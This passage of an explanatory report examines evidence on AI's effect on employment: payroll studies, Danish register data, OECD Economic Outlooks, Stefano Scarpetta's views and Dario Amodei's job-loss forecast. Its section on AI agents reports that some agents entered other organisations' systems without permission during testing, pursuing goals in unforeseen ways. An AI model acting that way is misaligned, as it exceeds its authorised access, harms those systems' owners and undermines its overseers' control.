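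The cases are useful for showing how AI can reduce a firm's need for labour without any dismissals. But a hundred cases cannot show how common any of this is, and a manager who chose an AI system has some reason to describe its introduction as humane.

### Payroll and administrative records

Payroll records avoid the problem of relying on managers' and workers' own accounts. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, covering millions of workers up to September 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment since late 2022 had fallen by 6% among people aged 22 to 25 and risen by 6% to 9% among older workers.

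Those years also brought higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring, which might have hurt the same young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared more and less exposed occupations within the same firm at the same time, since a company's bad year should have hurt young workers in both groups. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs still fell by 16% relative to the least exposed. (The paper also gives the decline as 15 log points, which is closer to 14%.) The result did not depend on technology firms. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, while young people's employment grew in occupations where people mostly used AI to assist with their work.

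The control cannot remove every influence other than AI. A firm may have cut junior programmers because it hired too many in 2021, while keeping its junior accountants, and that would look like an effect of AI. The three economists cautioned that other factors may explain part of the pattern. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI but had no direct record of which firms used it.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from the Danish central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, does identify which firms use AI. It combined an official survey of firms' technology with a register of every wage payment in Denmark. For each firm that first used AI in 2023, it estimated the employment trend from 2021 and 2022 and measured how far employment later departed from that trend. It then compared these departures with those of firms in the same industry that did not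 use AI.

By late 2025, employment at firms that had adopted AI was about 11% further below trend than at other firms. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time employees, where employment was about 15% below trend. Larger adopters had stayed on trend. The small firms had hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. Across all adopters, employment was 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% below in other occupations. Young university graduates were among the most affected.

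Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. A firm may adopt AI as part of a plan to stay small, and that plan would then explain both the adoption and the lower hiring. Two years is also a short period for estimating a trend, especially when it includes the recovery from the pandemic. Still, adopters and non-adopters had followed their respective trends almost identically until 2023, so a pre-existing difference between them is a less likely explanation.

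Both studies found little or no effect on pay. The 27% estimate was based on the views of experts in 2021, who saw the greatest automation risk in manual work. The payroll records instead show the clearest declines in employment among young people in office jobs, many of them highly educated.

### Falling hiring with stable employment

The directorate's survey results and the payroll records are compatible because the number of people a firm employs depends on two flows:

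employment next year = employment this year + hires − departures

A firm with 100 workers that loses 15 a year to retirement, study or other jobs must hire 15 replacements to stay the same size. If AI lets it hire only ten, it has 95 workers after a year without dismissing anyone. If firms like this employ a tenth of the workforce and employment everywhere else grows by 1%, total employment still rises by 0.4%. In Denmark, the AI-adopting firms that shrank employed too few people to affect the national total.

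Departures can fall as well. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has dropped most in the occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Contract terminations have also declined, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. If only ten people leave the example firm and it hires ten, its headcount stays at 100, but outsiders have five fewer openings. People looking for a first job suffer most from this, since they have no job to keep. Scarpetta's earlier research on employment protection dealt with a similar division between people with jobs and people looking for one.

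Asking employers whether headcount rose or fell will miss much of this. A company that grew by 1% with AI but would have grown by 5% without it counts among the 39% of AI-using employers whose headcount rose. In the Danish data, the same company would be below its trend. A survey of its workers would also leave out the graduates it did not hire.

The OECD brief found greater risk for people at large employers, while the Danish decline was confined to small ones. This difference is harder to explain. It may partly be because large Danish adopters also moved employment away from exposed occupations, even though their total headcount stayed on trend. A large employer is also more likely to have cut at least one team because of AI, and so to report a reduction. But the two studies cover different countries and years, and neither was designed to test the other.

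AI is also far from the only reason for weak hiring. Bonin and colleagues attributed only about a quarter of the extra decline in Denmark's AI-exposed industries to firms' adoption of AI. In Germany, 29% of personnel managers were hiring no beginners in late 2026, but only 4% of them gave AI or automation as a reason, according to ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026) ("One in three HR managers currently hires no entry-level staff"). Ketheeswaran (2026), in *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* ("AI as a job killer for new entrants?"), reported no general fall in German employment from AI. The effect on younger people was negative and growing, but small compared with the business cycle's.

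Employers expect AI's effect on employment to grow. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment at their own firm over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to reduce employment by an average of 0.7%, while employees expected an increase of 0.5%.

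## Scarpetta's stated views on AI

Scarpetta expects AI to make economies more productive and many jobs better if governments manage its risks. He has made this case in a signed book chapter and in remarks to journalists. The OECD's own findings on AI are in the two Economic Outlooks of 2026.

### The 2025 chapter

While still running the employment directorate, Scarpetta co-wrote a chapter on AI and labour policy for a book from ASTRID, an Italian public policy foundation. Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta (2025), in *Gli interventi pubblici per governare gli impatti dell’intelligenza artificiale* ("Public measures to govern the effects of artificial intelligence"), described a debate between enthusiasts, who see mostly AI's potential, and pessimists, who imagine dystopian futures. They wanted evidence to guide people between the two, but admitted that the technology was changing too fast to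 study easily. Scarpetta put his name to the chapter, but he might have written it differently alone, since it has a co-author and follows the OECD's principles on AI.

They argued that AI differs from earlier automation in at least three ways. It can take over much non-repetitive cognitive work, so highly skilled occupations are the most exposed. It is likely to spread through every occupation and industry, whereas robots mainly affected manufacturing. And it is advancing so quickly that the labour market has little time to adjust, which could raise frictional unemployment, the number of people between jobs who are still looking for a suitable one.

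They still thought low-skilled occupations were at the greatest risk of automation, and cited the directorate's 27% estimate, although it predates much of the rapid progress they described. They gave no figure for how much unemployment might rise, so their point about speed is a judgement. It is also the part of the chapter closest to the more alarming forecasts.

They also argued that countries that do not invest in AI give up real benefits. AI can relieve people of repetitive tasks, ease labour shortages as populations age, and help public employment services match people to jobs and training. Labour inspectors could use it to enforce the law. The evidence for better working conditions came from workers' own reports in the 2022 OECD AI Surveys. Most of the other benefits were possibilities that nobody had yet measured on a large scale. In the same surveys, two in five workers expected AI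 to lower wages in their industry.

### What governments should do

About 40% of employers in those surveys said their workers' lack of AI skills was an obstacle to adoption. Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta wanted more training for low-skilled and older workers and for employees of small firms, who tend to have weaker digital skills and to receive less training. They criticised existing programmes for concentrating on digital skills and the expertise needed to build AI. Few taught communication, creativity, critical thinking or teamwork. They regarded these as human skills that complement AI, though this view rests on a prediction about what AI will not do well, which could soon be out of date.

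AI can make work safer by taking over dangerous tasks, but systems that monitor people's pace may also push them to hurry and ignore safety rules. Employers in most OECD countries must already assess and reduce hazards, including those from AI tools. The chapter's proposals would add risk assessments, audits and certification for AI systems used at work, and would strengthen labour inspectorates.

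Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta wanted employers to collect workers' data only for legitimate purposes and to explain what they collect and why. They also wanted workers to be able to correct or delete sensitive information, or limit its use, through their union if necessary. Bias can enter an AI system through unrepresentative data, and the system may then apply it to every job applicant. They therefore recommended impact assessments, and regular audits after an employer starts using a system. They left open whether AI makes it harder for a rejected applicant to have a discrimination complaint investigated.

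A worker cannot challenge an automated decision without knowing about it. Some American states already required employers to disclose their use of AI, but often only in hiring or monitoring. Explaining a decision is harder than disclosing it. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but in practice they often learn only what the system is designed to optimise. An applicant who learns that a recruitment system favours people likely to stay for five years still does not know why it rejected her.

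Liability is also unclear, partly because a system's output can change as it learns from new data. If a decision harms a worker, the fault may lie with the developer, the seller or the employer. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements before they sell it, and employers must follow the instructions for use.

Another way to establish responsibility is to require a person to approve or supervise important decisions. Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta warned that reviewers may accept the system's recommendations because they cannot understand them or have too many to check. A recruiter who must review 300 automated rejections in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, and can agree with one click but needs time and a reason to disagree. The employer can then show that a person approved every decision, although nobody had a real chance to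 judge them. The chapter contains no measurements of how often this happens, but reviewers have a clear incentive to agree, and a law that only requires a signature does not change that incentive.

They supported social dialogue partly because the 2022 surveys had found better results at firms that consulted their workers, though this correlation may have other causes. They also recognised that AI could weaken social dialogue. Employers usually know more about their AI systems than workers' representatives do, and could use the systems to track people who try to organise. Union membership was already falling in most OECD countries. The chapter therefore called for support for unions and employers' associations in industries where few collective agreements apply, and for representatives who know enough about AI to negotiate over it.

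Some of the rules the chapter cited offered less protection than it suggested. It listed the American Algorithmic Accountability Act among existing rules, but this was only a bill. It also cited AI guidelines that the US Department of Labor had written under a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The OECD was drafting its own Recommendation on AI in the labour market, which would not be binding.

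### The June 2026 Economic Outlook

After he became Chief Economist, Scarpetta wrote about AI mainly as a form of investment. In *Under pressure*, his editorial for the June Economic Outlook, Scarpetta (2026) gave strong AI investment as one reason the world economy had started the year well. His main subject was the conflict in the Middle East, which had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and raised energy prices. He warned that if the disruption lasted well into 2027, investment in energy-intensive AI would weaken significantly and financial markets would be more likely to fall. He did not mention AI's effect on jobs.

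Investment in AI can raise output without raising productivity. A company that builds a data centre pays builders and chipmakers straight away, whether or not anyone later makes good use of the computers. Productivity rises only when other firms use AI to produce more with the same resources.

In the body of the report, the OECD (2026) saw "no signs of widespread labour displacement" at the industry level from firms' adoption of AI. Its economists compared job vacancies in the industries most exposed to AI, such as information technology, finance and professional services, with vacancies in other industries. Over the year to April 2026, vacancies increased more in the exposed industries in most economies with data, though not in the United States. The OECD lists Scarpetta as one of the report's five general supervisors, but other economists wrote the chapter containing this finding, and the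 report was published under the Secretary-General's responsibility.

Fortune (2026) summed up the finding as "so far, AI is not killing jobs", which goes further than the data. If a bank advertises ten more posts for software specialists and eight fewer for trainees, its vacancies rise by two, and the industry total does not show the loss for beginners. Vacancies are also openings rather than hires. The OECD reported that a shortage of workers with digital skills was holding back AI adoption, and hard-to-fill posts stay open longer, which raises the number of vacancies at any one time.

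The same chapter reported that the employment rate across the OECD had fallen for people aged 15 to 24 and risen for those aged 55 to 64. It did not attribute these changes to AI. But the fall among the young, the American exception and the American payroll study of young workers all suggest that stable industry totals could hide losses for beginners.

### Inequality and share prices

In his October 2026 interview with El Financiero, Scarpetta was optimistic about AI but thought it could worsen the world's already serious inequalities, though he did not forecast by how much. He wanted people to keep checking whether the technology was good for human beings.

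The 2025 chapter explains why AI could either reduce or increase inequality. In some occupations, AI has helped less skilled workers more than their skilled colleagues, which narrows the gap between them. But workers without access to AI may fall behind, and small firms often cannot afford good systems. Inequality could therefore fall within a call centre that uses AI while the gap between it and competitors without AI grows.

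The interviewer also asked whether AI shares were in a bubble like the dot-com bubble, which burst in 2000. Scarpetta did not think so. He said the seven largest American technology companies had, until recently, paid for much of their AI investment out of their own income, but had also borrowed a good deal in recent years. He added that share prices could fall if investment of $1.3 trillion by the end of 2028 or 2029 failed to earn the returns that markets expected.

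The borrowing weakens his comparison. If a data centre funded from profits fails, the company's shareholders bear the loss, but a company that borrowed the money may be unable to repay its lenders, who may then have to lend less to other firms. In December the OECD itself warned that growing debt and complicated financing could worsen a market fall and spread it through the financial system.

### Growth and risk in the December 2026 Economic Outlook

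The December report's estimate that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth is model-based, not a gain that statisticians have already observed, and it depends on wider and more intensive use. The extra growth accumulates roughly like this:

extra productivity after ten years = (1 + extra annual growth)^10 − 1

An extra 0.2 points of growth a year would make productivity about 2% higher after ten years than it would otherwise be, and an extra 0.6 points would make it about 6% higher. In the typical OECD country, output per worker was growing by 1.2% a year at the end of 2025, so even the top of the range would raise the growth rate only by half. Over ten years, output per worker would rise by 12.7% without the extra growth, by 14.9% with 0.2 points more and by 19.5% with 0.6 points more.

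The report also includes a scenario in which high energy prices coincide with a fall in share prices. The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026) reports that this would lower global growth by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028, to 2.6% and 2.7%, from the 3.3% that the OECD expects in each year. These figures are for both shocks combined, so they do not estimate the effect of an AI crash alone.

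Scarpetta presented this scenario to journalists on 4 December. *全球经济面临哪些AI风险* ("Which AI risks does the global economy face?"; 冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that he stressed it was not the OECD's central forecast but called it bleak and worrying. Common Dreams' headline, *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’* (2026), seems to quote this remark.

Such results depend heavily on their assumptions. Ana Galvao, an analyst at Bloomberg, modelled a 20% fall in American shares with a sharp rise in uncertainty, higher borrowing costs for companies and a temporary halt to data centre investment. In that simulation, world output fell by 1.3% in the first year, or about $1.6 trillion, nearly twice the OECD's estimate of 0.7 points.

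The OECD also said that AI investments might lose value even if the technology succeeds, because the most advanced AI chips have been providing 49% more computing power per dollar each year. If this continued, the computing power of a $30,000 chip would cost about $13,500 two years later. A company that had planned to recover the chip's cost over five years would have to compete with firms using much cheaper equipment. If it had offered its chips as security for a loan, it would also find it harder to borrow again.

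Slow adoption therefore gives workers more time to adjust, but the companies building data centres need customers soon. If most firms take years to reorganise their work around AI, the job losses people fear may come slowly or not at all, but investors will wait longer for returns and share prices will be more likely to fall.

### Harm from AI agents

The December report also discusses AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of actions with little supervision. According to 冯, the OECD noted that in 2026 some agents had connected to the internet during testing and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Faulty software or deliberate misuse was only part of the cause, as agents had also pursued their goals in ways their developers had not foreseen. An agent can use the passwords and tools its operator has authorised, which makes harmful actions harder to predict and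 detect. AI can also strengthen an organisation's defences, but it may leave people less time to find and contain an attack.

The OECD modelled several serious incidents in the United States, from the failure of AI inside commercial software to an AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure. The estimated losses ranged from $11 billion to $85 billion. Even the highest is about a tenth of the output the world would lose in 2027 in the scenario of high energy prices and falling shares. But each estimate covers a single incident, and the OECD was less certain about indirect effects. Bank customers have sometimes withdrawn deposits after a cyberattack, leading banks to lend less, but nobody yet knows whether an AI incident would have the same effect.

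The unauthorised access actually happened, but the dollar losses were simulated. In response, Scarpetta said on 4 December that AI had enormous potential to raise growth but that governments had to work together to control its risks. He also called for closer cooperation between public authorities and AI developers, because developers know best what their models can do.

Developers have information that governments need, but they have a commercial interest in how governments use it. Cooperation would therefore work better if authorities could test the models themselves instead of relying on the companies' accounts. His 2025 proposals for workplace audits and certification follow the same logic. El Financiero's interviewer wrote that he avoids apocalyptic visions of AI, and neither the 2025 chapter nor the June editorial discusses human extinction or humanity losing control of AI.

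### A forecast of rapid job loss

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has forecast much faster change. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. He argued that AI models were improving quickly and that employers would increasingly use them to replace workers rather than assist them.

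The OECD's productivity estimate implies a much slower process. If AI allowed firms to produce the same output with a tenth fewer workers after five years, output per worker would be 11% higher. That is an extra 2.1% a year, more than three times the top of the OECD's range. If Amodei is right about the scale of replacement, the OECD has probably greatly underestimated the productivity gain, unless there were a recession in which unemployed people spent less and output fell along with employment.

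The evidence so far favours the view that AI will displace workers slowly. The OECD found no widespread displacement in its 2026 surveys, and intensive use of AI is still rare. Scarpetta's earlier research found that strict dismissal rules slow job reallocation, and these rules would also delay layoffs in much of Europe.

But Amodei's five years run until May 2030, so it is too early to refute him with figures from 2026. Low use today may only mean that most of the effect is still to come. The three differences in the 2025 chapter also support his case, since a technology that can do skilled office work, spreads through every industry and improves quickly could replace workers faster than robots did. Employment among young people in exposed occupations has fallen, which is the direction he predicted, but the declines are far smaller than a loss of half of all entry-level posts.

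Scarpetta and Amodei disagree mostly about how quickly firms will reorganise. Scarpetta's data describe firms that mostly have not yet reorganised, while Amodei was predicting what firms would do once the models were good enough. If Amodei is right, entry-level openings in exposed occupations should fall sharply well before total unemployment rises, because firms can stop hiring sooner and more cheaply than they can dismiss people.
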